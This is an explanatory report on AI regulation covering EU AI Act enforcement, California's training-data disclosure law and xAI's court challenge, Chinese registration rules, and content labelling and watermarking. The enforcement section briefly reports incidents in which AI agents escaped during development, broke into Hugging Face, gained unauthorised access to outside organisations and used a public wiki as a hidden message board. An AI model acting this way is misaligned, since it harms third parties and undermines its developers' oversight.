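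Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, while a start-up with almost no sales could still be fined up to €15 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving false or incomplete answers or for refusing access to a model.

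The AI Office has also opened channels for outsiders to report developers for suspected violations. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), companies that build on a model can report its developer, and people who work with developers can report them confidentially. The channel for companies may be especially useful, because they are the only outsiders who routinely see part of the documentation.

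### What the AI Office has done since August

So far, the AI Office has sent providers requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the office's enforcement powers took effect, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

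In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests but did not name the recipients. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had published no training-data summary or had ignored its informal questions. A company that does not answer a request can expect a second one, and then risks a fine.

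The pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic grew in September. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. Cornelißen points out that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks, so the date of the report could show whether the company filed it in time. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 11 September, Regnier told reporters that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

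According to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office sent information requests to both companies in October after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a second incident, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

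Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, orders or fines against a model developer under these rules.

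If the AI Office opens a case, the companies will probably argue that the Act doesn't apply. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the incidents as a test of that limit. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. A Commission official answered that the office will not police testing as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so by this reasoning the Act applies to the break-in.

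The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but this limit does not seem to help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. The official's approach also makes the law depend on where an escaped model does its damage. An identical escape that harmed only a company in Brazil would not be covered, although it would reveal the same weakness in the developer's precautions. The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on the role of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, in the break-in.

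### Too much disclosure or too little

Kaplan's complaint that the Code exceeds the Act is partly right. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, but the Code requires companies to act on both. The Code's defenders reply that Article 55 is too general to follow without such a guide, and that the Act itself called for a code to spell out the duties. Most importantly, signing is voluntary, so Meta can defend a narrower reading of the Act, in court if necessary. Refusing to sign may bring Meta extra questions from the Commission, but it's hard to see how the AI Office could check a company that follows its own method without asking about it.

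Campaigners have the opposite complaint. Nearly everything a developer writes under these rules goes to the AI Office or business customers, so outside researchers cannot check it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those reports, including the figures for computing power and the test results.

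The case for confidentiality is strongest for the most sensitive documents. A developer can show the AI Office how it tested a model's knowledge of pathogens, which it could not safely publish, and it may be more candid about weaknesses if competitors will not read the report. Confidential reporting works only if the office has the staff and expertise to question what it receives. Confidentiality is harder to defend for other items on the form, such as the energy used to train a model. Publishing that figure would not help anyone build a weapon and would give competitors little beyond a rough idea of the training budget. The same goes for the names and dates of outside evaluations, which British parliamentarians had to request from Google by letter.

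## Training-data disclosure and the free-speech challenge to it

Most of what developers write for the AI Office stays confidential, but they must publish a summary of their training data. California has required a similar summary since January 2026, under AB 2013. The EU mainly wanted to help copyright owners and other affected people enforce their rights, while California wanted to help consumers choose between AI products. xAI has sued to block the California law, and the case may settle how far American states can go in making developers publish facts about their models.

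### The European template and California's twelve topics

The European Commission published a template for the EU summary in July 2025. A developer states how much text, images, audio and video it used, choosing from broad size bands. It names the largest public datasets and discloses whether it licensed data from copyright owners, used its customers' data or trained on the output of other models. For material taken from the web, it names its crawlers, gives the collection period and lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The developer also describes how it respected copyright owners' opt-outs and removed illegal material.

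AB 2013 requires the developer of a generative AI system to disclose a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The summary must cover at least twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists. The developer must give the datasets' sources or owners, their size, the types of data in them and how they serve the system's purpose. It must disclose whether it bought or licensed the datasets and whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information or aggregate consumer information. It must also explain how and why it cleaned the data, and state when it collected the data, when it first used them and whether it used synthetic (software-generated) data.

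| | EU training-data summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, including open-source models | Anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system offered to Californians, even for free |
| Older models | Released before August 2025: due by August 2027 | Released since January 2022: due by January 2026 |
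| Websites | Top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content | "Sources or owners" of datasets, with no set level of detail |
| Amount of data | Broad bands for each type of data | Number of data points, as a range or estimate if necessary |
| Who enforces | The AI Office, which can fine developers | Probably the state attorney general |

California's law covers many more developers than Europe's because it has no computing threshold. A three-person company that releases a small image generator must publish a summary in California, even if the model was trained with too little computing power to count as general-purpose in Europe. The only exemptions are for systems used solely for security, for operating aircraft or for federal defence.

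The law is also much harder to enforce because it has no penalty clause. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the attorney general to rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how a court counted violations. Private individuals can sue under it only if they lost money or property.

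### What an illustrator can find out

Suppose an illustrator suspects that a developer trained an image model on her drawings. The summary required by California law may give her a dataset and a collection period to check. But Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. If the developer names a public dataset, she can look for her drawings in it. The collection period might also rule out her latest work. But if the summary mentions only publicly available images from the internet, she still won't know whether the developer used her drawings.

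The European list of domains might include a large site where an artist posts her drawings, but it would not show whether the crawler took her pages. If she posts only on her own small website, the site will probably fall outside the top 10% and so won't appear on the list.

Some of California's twelve questions have the same answer for nearly every large model. Copyright protects most writing and pictures automatically, so almost any developer that trains on the open web has to disclose that its data include copyrighted material. Almost any such developer also has to disclose that its data include personal information. A man who once posted about his divorce on a forum can learn that a chatbot's training data included personal information, but not whether they included his post.

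OpenAI and Anthropic have posted training-data summaries under AB 2013. Sokhansanj described both as high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so". xAI posted its own on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued, and later described it in court as a "high-level, limited disclosure that does not reveal its trade secrets". As of January 2026, the attorney general had issued no guidance on how much detail is enough.

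Copyright owners can also demand information by suing, but this is slow and expensive, and the answers may still be incomplete. Meta listed nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data, and in September 2026 a federal judge called the idea that it had used only nine "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

### Three gaps between the aims and the rules

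*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports data transparency but argues that current rules mostly fail to deliver it. It describes three "disclosure fallacies", the first of which is a mismatch between what legislators want to achieve and what they ask for. It distinguishes documentation, which describes the data and how the developer got them, from access to the data themselves. The most limited form of access is a membership query, which lets someone check whether the training data included a document they submit. Wider forms let outsiders see a sample or the whole dataset.

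The illustrator and the man who posted about his divorce both need a membership query, which would tell them whether their own material is in the training data, but AB 2013 and the EU summary give them only documentation. A query service would also have difficulties, because a short phrase or a widely copied picture can appear in thousands of places, and the developer would have to decide how close a match counts.

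The second gap is between the rules and their enforcement. An outsider who can only question a finished model usually can't tell whether its developer's summary is true. A model can memorise a passage without reproducing it, even when someone tries hard to extract it. If the developer hands over a dataset, researchers can test whether the text is more predictable to the model than similar text it never saw, which would be evidence that the developer used it. Showing that a developer left something out is much harder, because researchers have to guess what to test for. Questioning the model also can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues think enforcement may have to start with complaints from consumers, or from the workers and vendors who supplied the data and know that a summary is wrong.

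The third gap is that disclosure may not change how companies behave or what people understand. Shen and colleagues cite Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who found that most people neither understand nor use the information that disclosure laws produce. A useless disclosure can even do harm if it makes people think a problem has been solved.

They see two ways to close the first gap. Legislators could demand more revealing disclosures, or researchers could develop techniques that verify a developer's claims without exposing the data.

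This criticism seems right about individual copyright and privacy claims, but it is less convincing about the broader uses of a summary. Few shoppers will read one, but a journalist can compare ten and notice which company licensed nothing, and a hospital's purchasing department can ask why a medical product was trained on no medical datasets. These readers need more than a paragraph of generalities, though not a list of every document. Developers object most strongly to the kind of detail that would help these readers.

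### Trade secrets

xAI makes the case for secrecy at length in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asked a federal court in January to suspend AB 2013 as it applies to xAI. The company argues that most developers use similar methods, so much of the difference in quality between models comes from the choice of data. In its example, any developer looking for legal data would think of collecting rulings from court websites, but one that also thinks of a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia, has an advantage until its rivals read about it. xAI makes the same argument about the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them.

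Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. xAI requires employees to sign confidentiality agreements and limits who can see each dataset. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This objection isn't quite fair, because xAI claims its selection of sources as a secret, and a company can keep such a selection confidential without owning the sources.

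The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. xAI makes two versions of the argument that disclosure is a taking. The simpler one is that publishing a secret destroys its owner's right to exclude others from it, and that this is always a taking. The alternative relies on the balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), in which a court weighs the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

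The dates support xAI's argument about its expectations for its earlier models but weaken it for later ones. xAI started developing models in early 2023 and first released Grok-1 two months before AB 2013 was introduced in January 2024. But Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2024, so when xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, it knew that it would soon have to describe their training data.

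xAI also cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which complicates the comparison between AB 2013 and a food label. In that case, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose each brand's ingredients, because it took their trade secrets. But that law required the ingredients to be listed in order of quantity, while AB 2013 allows ranges and a high-level summary. Whether xAI loses anything of value depends on how much detail California requires, which is still unknown.

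OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries therefore weaken xAI's claim. Sokhansanj points out that if California accepts them, xAI will have to show why it can't write something equally general. Such vague summaries make the law easier to defend, though they are nearly useless to the illustrator. Information is no longer secret once its owner has published it anywhere, so when xAI's EU summary lists the main domains the company scraped, xAI can hardly claim in California that the same list is confidential.

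### The ruling of 4 March 2026

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while a case continues. To get one, a company generally has to show, among other things, that it is likely to win in the end. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he first rejected California's attempt to end the case on the ground that xAI faced no real threat. The company had disclosed little and did not want to disclose more, and the state would not promise to leave it alone.

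Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found xAI's argument too abstract. The company had described what AI developers in general might lose, but had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. xAI also conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". It could fix this part of its case by giving specifics, and courts often let companies file sensitive material under seal.

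xAI also argued that AB 2013 is too vague to obey. A law violates due process if ordinary people can't tell what it requires, or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it however they like. The Act does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI wrote that it could not tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. It also pointed out that one clause refers to data used to "train" a system and another to data used in its "development", which could include far more. Bernal replied that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty, and that a list of twelve topics gives a company a fair idea of what to write. He postponed deciding how training differs from development and whether a company must describe the data behind a model it licensed from someone else.

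xAI came closest to winning on free speech.

### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a speaker's right to stay silent as well as to speak, and this right covers companies and plain statements of fact. Governments can still compel some speech, such as warnings on medicines. Courts use three tests to judge compelled speech, and Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the choice of test can decide the case.

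AB 2013 would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny, the default test for laws that dictate what someone must say. It dictates content by listing the topics a developer must write about. To pass the test, a law must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. Helping people choose a chatbot is a reasonable aim but probably not a compelling one. The law is not narrow either, because it covers models released since 2022, including some that hardly anyone still uses, and the state could have asked for something less intrusive.

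xAI also contends that the law discriminates by viewpoint, which would make it even harder to defend. It points to the exemptions for security, aviation and defence, and to a legislative analysis that mentions "implicit and explicit biases" in data. Sokhansanj considers the argument from the exemptions weak, since a defence system is not a point of view. Bernal found that the remark about bias came from a union federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute tries to change what models produce.

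California can avoid strict scrutiny if the summaries are commercial speech. The narrowest definition covers only speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement, and the summaries don't propose one. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, also counts information about an actual or potential transaction as commercial speech. Bernal thought the summaries fit this broader definition. For example, someone choosing between medical chatbots may want to know whether their developers trained them on medical data.

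Commercial speech usually gets an intermediate test named after *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case about advertising by an electricity company. It has three parts:

- **Is the government's interest substantial?** California wants consumers to make informed choices. Bernal noted that consumers' curiosity alone is generally not enough, but the state may be able to show more than that.
- **Does the law directly advance that interest?** xAI argues that consumers care about how well a model performs and can't judge it from a description of its data. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of the information.
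- **Does the law go further than necessary?** Bernal left this open. xAI might yet prove that general summaries are of little use, or that California could have achieved as much by asking for less.

He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning under this test, but not a likelihood. Shen and colleagues wrote their paper to improve transparency laws, yet xAI's lawyers could cite it as evidence that the required summaries don't achieve the state's aims. If the state responded by demanding more detail, it would strengthen the trade-secret claim.

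California has a good reply, however, to xAI's argument that customers learn more about performance from the test results in its model cards. If a test's questions were also in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and a buyer can't tell from the score. The Center for AI and Digital Policy and a group of AI researchers listed this contamination among the problems that undisclosed data can hide, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). A general summary of the data might not expose contamination either, but the risk shows why training data matter even to someone who cares only about performance.

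The easiest test for a government to pass comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. A compelled disclosure passes if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Most of the twelve topics are factual, such as when a developer collected its data, but two are less so. Determining whether a dataset contains copyrighted material can require a legal opinion, and explaining how data further a system's purpose takes some judgement. The burden looks modest if a short web page is enough, though xAI says it would have to catalogue years of datasets for models it has since replaced.

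The hardest requirement in the test is that the disclosure be "uncontroversial." Since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices about abortion, companies have argued that many ordinary facts are controversial too. The Ninth Circuit accepted that cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate were controversial because scientists disagreed about the risk. It had earlier upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones. The heated dispute over training on copyrighted work is about whether it is lawful and fair, while AB 2013 only requires developers to disclose whether it happened. The law would therefore very probably pass this test.

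Bernal was inclined to agree that the summaries are factual and uncontroversial. He applied *Central Hudson* anyway, because the Supreme Court has mostly confined *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct misleading advertisements.

### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May 2026 that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta answered in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)).

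Several groups filed briefs supporting California on or shortly before 22 July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed with 28 scholars and civil-society groups, calls AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". The group says that someone who asks a chatbot for relationship advice may want to know whether the developer trained it on other people's private details, and that a company in a regulated industry may want to know whether a product could expose it to lawsuits. It argues that the court should apply *Zauderer*, and that disclosure is the lightest form of regulation available when sellers know so much more than buyers.

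The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government, also took California's side. In its brief, summarised in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues for relaxed review of laws that help accurate information about commercial products reach the public. Under that standard, xAI would have to show that the law unduly burdens its speech, and the institute thinks xAI has not done so.

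A serious worry on the other side is that if any fact that might interest a customer counts as commercial speech, a state could compel businesses to publish almost anything about themselves. A hostile legislature might, for example, require developers to disclose how much of their news data came from left-wing or right-wing outlets, and leave customers and politicians to draw conclusions. Bernal acknowledged that some people will use AB 2013's summaries to avoid models they consider politically biased, but he saw this as one legitimate use among many. A court that wants to allow AB 2013 but forbid the news requirement would have to distinguish the two, and the most obvious basis is *Zauderer*'s requirement that a disclosure be uncontroversial.

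The Ninth Circuit heard argument in xAI's appeal of Bernal's decision on 18 November 2026. The court had published no ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and none had appeared by early December. AB 2013 remains in force. Even if California wins, xAI can return to Bernal's court with more evidence. The appeals court's reasoning may matter more than the result, because other legislatures are considering similar duties, including Congress, in the proposed AI Foundation Model Transparency Act.

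### What the climate ruling adds

Nine days before the argument, another panel of the same court decided a closely related case, in which business groups had challenged two California laws on climate disclosure. SB 253 requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse-gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish reports on the financial risks climate change poses to them.

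Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines the three groups into which SB 253 divides emissions. Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces. Scope 2 covers the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else connected with its business, including the emissions of its suppliers and customers.

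A divided panel let California enforce the Scope 1 and 2 reporting requirements, but held that the Scope 3 requirements and all of SB 261 probably violate the First Amendment. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's "own operations" that matter to investors. The figures "function like product warnings in capital markets", and reporting them doesn't require a company to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test was available. It found that the state had substantial interests in informing investors and cutting emissions, and it credited studies in which mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

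Scope 3 emissions depend on what other companies and people do. The majority thought these figures too remote from the reporting company's operations to be commercial speech, and the requirement to disclose them failed strict scrutiny. The majority held that SB 261 has a different flaw, because it makes companies disclose "subjective ideological assessments" and answer a "speculative and contested policy question".

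The ruling is preliminary, and the parties had until about 23 November to ask for a rehearing by a larger panel. But while it stands, other three-judge panels of the Ninth Circuit, including the one deciding xAI's case, must normally follow it.

Most of AB 2013 looks like Scope 1, since dataset size, collection dates and cleaning methods are all facts about what the developer itself did. The law's disclosures are also more directly connected with commerce, because a summary describes a product that people can use or buy, while an emissions figure describes a company they might invest in. xAI's best comparison is between copyright status and Scope 3, because both depend on third parties. A developer can't easily find out who owns the rights to billions of web pages. But it chose to copy those pages, whereas a car maker doesn't choose how far its customers drive.

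California had stronger evidence in the climate case than it seems to have for AB 2013. It could cite studies in which disclosure cut emissions, whereas Shen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that training-data summaries will have a comparable effect. The state's simplest answer is that AB 2013 does not need such an effect, because the law is meant to inform consumers and does so when someone reads a summary.

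### Are safety reports more exposed than facts?

The safety frameworks and risk summaries that California's SB 53 requires are harder to fit in the Scope 1 category. To assess whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, a developer has to predict what strangers will do with it. Experts disagree about such predictions, and politicians disagree about whether the subject deserves attention. A company could argue that this is the kind of speculative and contested question that got SB 261 blocked.

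Anyone challenging SB 53 could also cite two 2024 decisions that Sokhansanj and Arnold discuss. In one, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products pose to children and how they reduce those risks, because it required businesses "to opine on" harmful content. In the other, the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report on how they moderate hate speech and misinformation. Like those laws, SB 53 uses the state's own categories of harm.

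California has several answers. SB 261 required companies to report how a worldwide problem might affect their finances, but SB 53 requires developers to report what their own products might do, which is closer to the product warnings that the court used as its comparison. An assessment also contains many facts, such as which tests the developer ran and how the model scored. The ruling in the children's case rested partly on the danger that companies would censor other people's speech, and a report on biological weapons raises much less of that concern. As for the frameworks, the panel in the social media case suggested that a state may require a company to publish its existing policies. SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks, so they don't have to adopt the state's opinion about how much risk is acceptable.

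Bernal treated AB 2013 as requiring companies to speak directly to the public. Under a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling on drug-price reports, such a requirement generally triggers strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. A confidential report to a state office might be reviewed less strictly. SB 53 also lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj notes, so it is less vulnerable than AB 2013 to the claim that California is taking their property.

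The requirement to publish risk assessments is the part of SB 53 most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. The required frameworks are somewhat safer, because they describe what a company has decided to do. Requiring companies to disclose plain facts, such as a model's release date or the names of its outside testers, is about as safe as requiring them to report Scope 1 emissions.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements and to tie each disclosure to a product. A cautious state could therefore require developers to publish their test results but not their conclusions about whether a model is dangerous. Such a law would be easier to defend but less useful. Few readers can tell from a table of scores whether a model is safe, and developers would not have to state a conclusion that they might later have to answer for.

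A court that objected only to the risk assessments would also have to decide whether the rest of SB 53 could stay in force without them. The same question has already come up in the climate case, where the Ninth Circuit sent SB 253 back to the lower court to decide whether the Scope 3 rules can be separated from the rest. If they can't, California could lose the Scope 1 and 2 reporting requirements that the judges had just upheld.

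## Registration, labels and notices to users

A company generally has to satisfy Chinese regulators before it offers a chatbot to the public in China, and those regulators are not bound by anything like the US First Amendment. These duties, like newer rules on labels and notices in Europe, California and South Korea, depend on who can use a product rather than on how much computing power went into training it.

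### Filing with the Chinese state

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, first required registration for software that recommends and ranks content. Since March 2022, a company whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file them within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the algorithm's type and field of use, a self-assessment and a text for publication. The public register lists the company, the product, a filing number and a short explanation of how the algorithm works.

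The generative AI measures of August 2023 also require a security assessment. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" system, in which a company files its algorithm with the central regulator and its generative service with the provincial one. The measures do not cover tools that only a company's own staff can use.

A technical document from February 2024, which later became a national standard, sets pass marks for the assessment. The developer checks at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It also writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion of state power to discrimination and trade-secret theft, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must pass. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions,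 so a developer can't pass by making a chatbot that avoids every political subject.

The register has grown quickly. Cui (2025) reports 64 generative services at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 by the end of 2025, plus 435 applications that run on a model already on file and only have to register locally. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 services and 46 applications for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert adds 72 and 49 for March and April, bringing the totals to 868 services and 530 applications.

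In China, providers of companion chatbots must now also send the provincial regulator a safety assessment before launch, and another when they reach 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users (Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*).

A parent in Shanghai can check whether a chatbot is on China's public list of registered services and which company runs it. She can't read the security assessment, so she won't know whether the product barely passed or how it answers children. The regulator sees the assessment before launch and can keep the product off the market. California's SB 53 doesn't let the state block a launch, but it makes developers publish reports that anyone can read, including rival developers and researchers who may spot a weak test. Only officials can catch a mistake in a Chinese filing, and they also check for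 political content that many users would want to read.

Since 1 September 2025, China has required providers to put visible labels on much AI-generated content and a hidden record in the file. Platforms must check uploaded files for that record. If they find it, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they don't find it but the uploader says they used AI, they label the content as possibly AI-generated. If they only detect traces of AI generation, they label it as suspected AI-generated. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must explain that the user is then responsible for labelling it, and must keep a log for at least six months.

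### Article 50 of the AI Act

The woman who asked a chatbot about a mortgage has no right to an explanation of its answer, but in the EU she must be told that it is a machine. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers, the companies that put chatbots on the market, to build in a notice saying so. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they show how regulators will probably read the article. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, though providers will probably need to repeat it for financial advice, AI companions and other risky uses. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count as notice, and neither does calling the chatbot an "assistant".

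Providers don't have to tell users that they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious, but the European Commission limits this exemption to cases with "almost no doubt left". It covers a coding tool sold only to professional programmers, but not a shop's helpdesk chatbot. An AI agent that emails a restaurant to book a table must tell the restaurant that it is an AI and whom it is acting for.

Providers of generative systems must also mark their output so that software can detect it. Computer code is exempt. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) explains that grammar correction and translation are also exempt, but AI-written summaries are not. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this requirement.

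Deployers must label deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. William Fry notes that the review must include fact-checking, and that a substantive AI edit after the editor signs off cancels the exemption. Companies that use software to read people's emotions or sort them by biometric traits must tell the people exposed to it.

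People acting in a purely personal capacity have no duty to label deepfakes, even those they post on social media. This exemption covers a good deal of the material that misleads people. The file should still contain the hidden mark, because the provider is responsible for adding it, but viewers would check for it only if they already suspected something.

### The code and its signatories

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one accepted way to comply. A provider adds two hidden marks to images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs: a signed metadata record and a watermark. Plain text copied from a chat window can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark. The provider must offer a detector, generally free of charge. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make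 their detectors work together, so that a journalist with a suspicious photograph doesn't have to try dozens of them. Deployers who sign the code use an icon with the letters "AI", or a spoken disclaimer for audio.

More than 180 organisations had signed by the time Article 50 took effect. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, as did Meta, which refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. xAI and the image company Midjourney are not on the list. When it signed, Meta warned that a growing array of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land (2026). The worry is reasonable, since people stop noticing a label that appears on everything.

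### California's version

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, was due to take effect in January 2026. An amending law, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August 2026, the same start date as Article 50.

| | EU: Article 50 and its code | California: SB 942 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must mark output | Providers of generative systems of any size | Providers with more than 1 million monthly users |
| Is text covered? | Yes, from about 200 tokens | No |
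| Hidden mark | Signed metadata and a watermark | Provider's name, system version, time and a unique identifier |
| Visible label | Deployers must label deepfakes and some text | Providers must offer users a label, which users can decline |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new violation |

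AB 853 also extends the duties beyond AI companies. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must show users any standard provenance data in a file and must not knowingly strip it. Camera and phone manufacturers must offer a way to mark genuine recordings on devices first produced for sale in California from 2028. Article 50 has no equivalent for platforms. The European Commission only encourages them to preserve marks, which is a serious weakness because most people see AI-generated pictures on a platform.

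### What survives copying and editing

A visible label is the only mark ordinary viewers notice, but it is also the easiest to remove. When OpenAI released its Sora 2 video app in autumn 2025, websites that erased the moving logo from its videos appeared within days.

A metadata record is stored in the same file as the picture. Most large companies use a standard called C2PA. The provider's software computes a hash, a short number that depends on the file's exact contents, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and if someone alters the picture, the hash no longer matches. This makes the record hard to forge but doesn't prevent its removal. Creatives Unite's *Roadmap to August* points out that taking a screenshot or uploading the file to some platforms removes the record. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with such a record to eight social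 platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial, and it put that notice in the video's description.

A watermark is part of the content itself. In a picture, it consists of tiny changes spread across the pixels. In text it works through word choice. In a scheme that researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, software uses the previous token to sort the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part, then nudges the model towards green. The sorting changes with every token, so readers don't notice a pattern. If the two parts are equal, a detector that knows the sorting rule calculates:

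**z = (green tokens − half of all tokens) ÷ (half the square root of all tokens)**

Suppose 140 of 200 tokens are green. Chance would produce about 100, so z is 40 ÷ 7.07, or 5.7. Unmarked text would score that high less than once in 100 million tries. The same proportion in a 20-token reply is 14 green tokens, and unmarked text would have at least that many about once in 17 tries, which is why very short text is hard to watermark.

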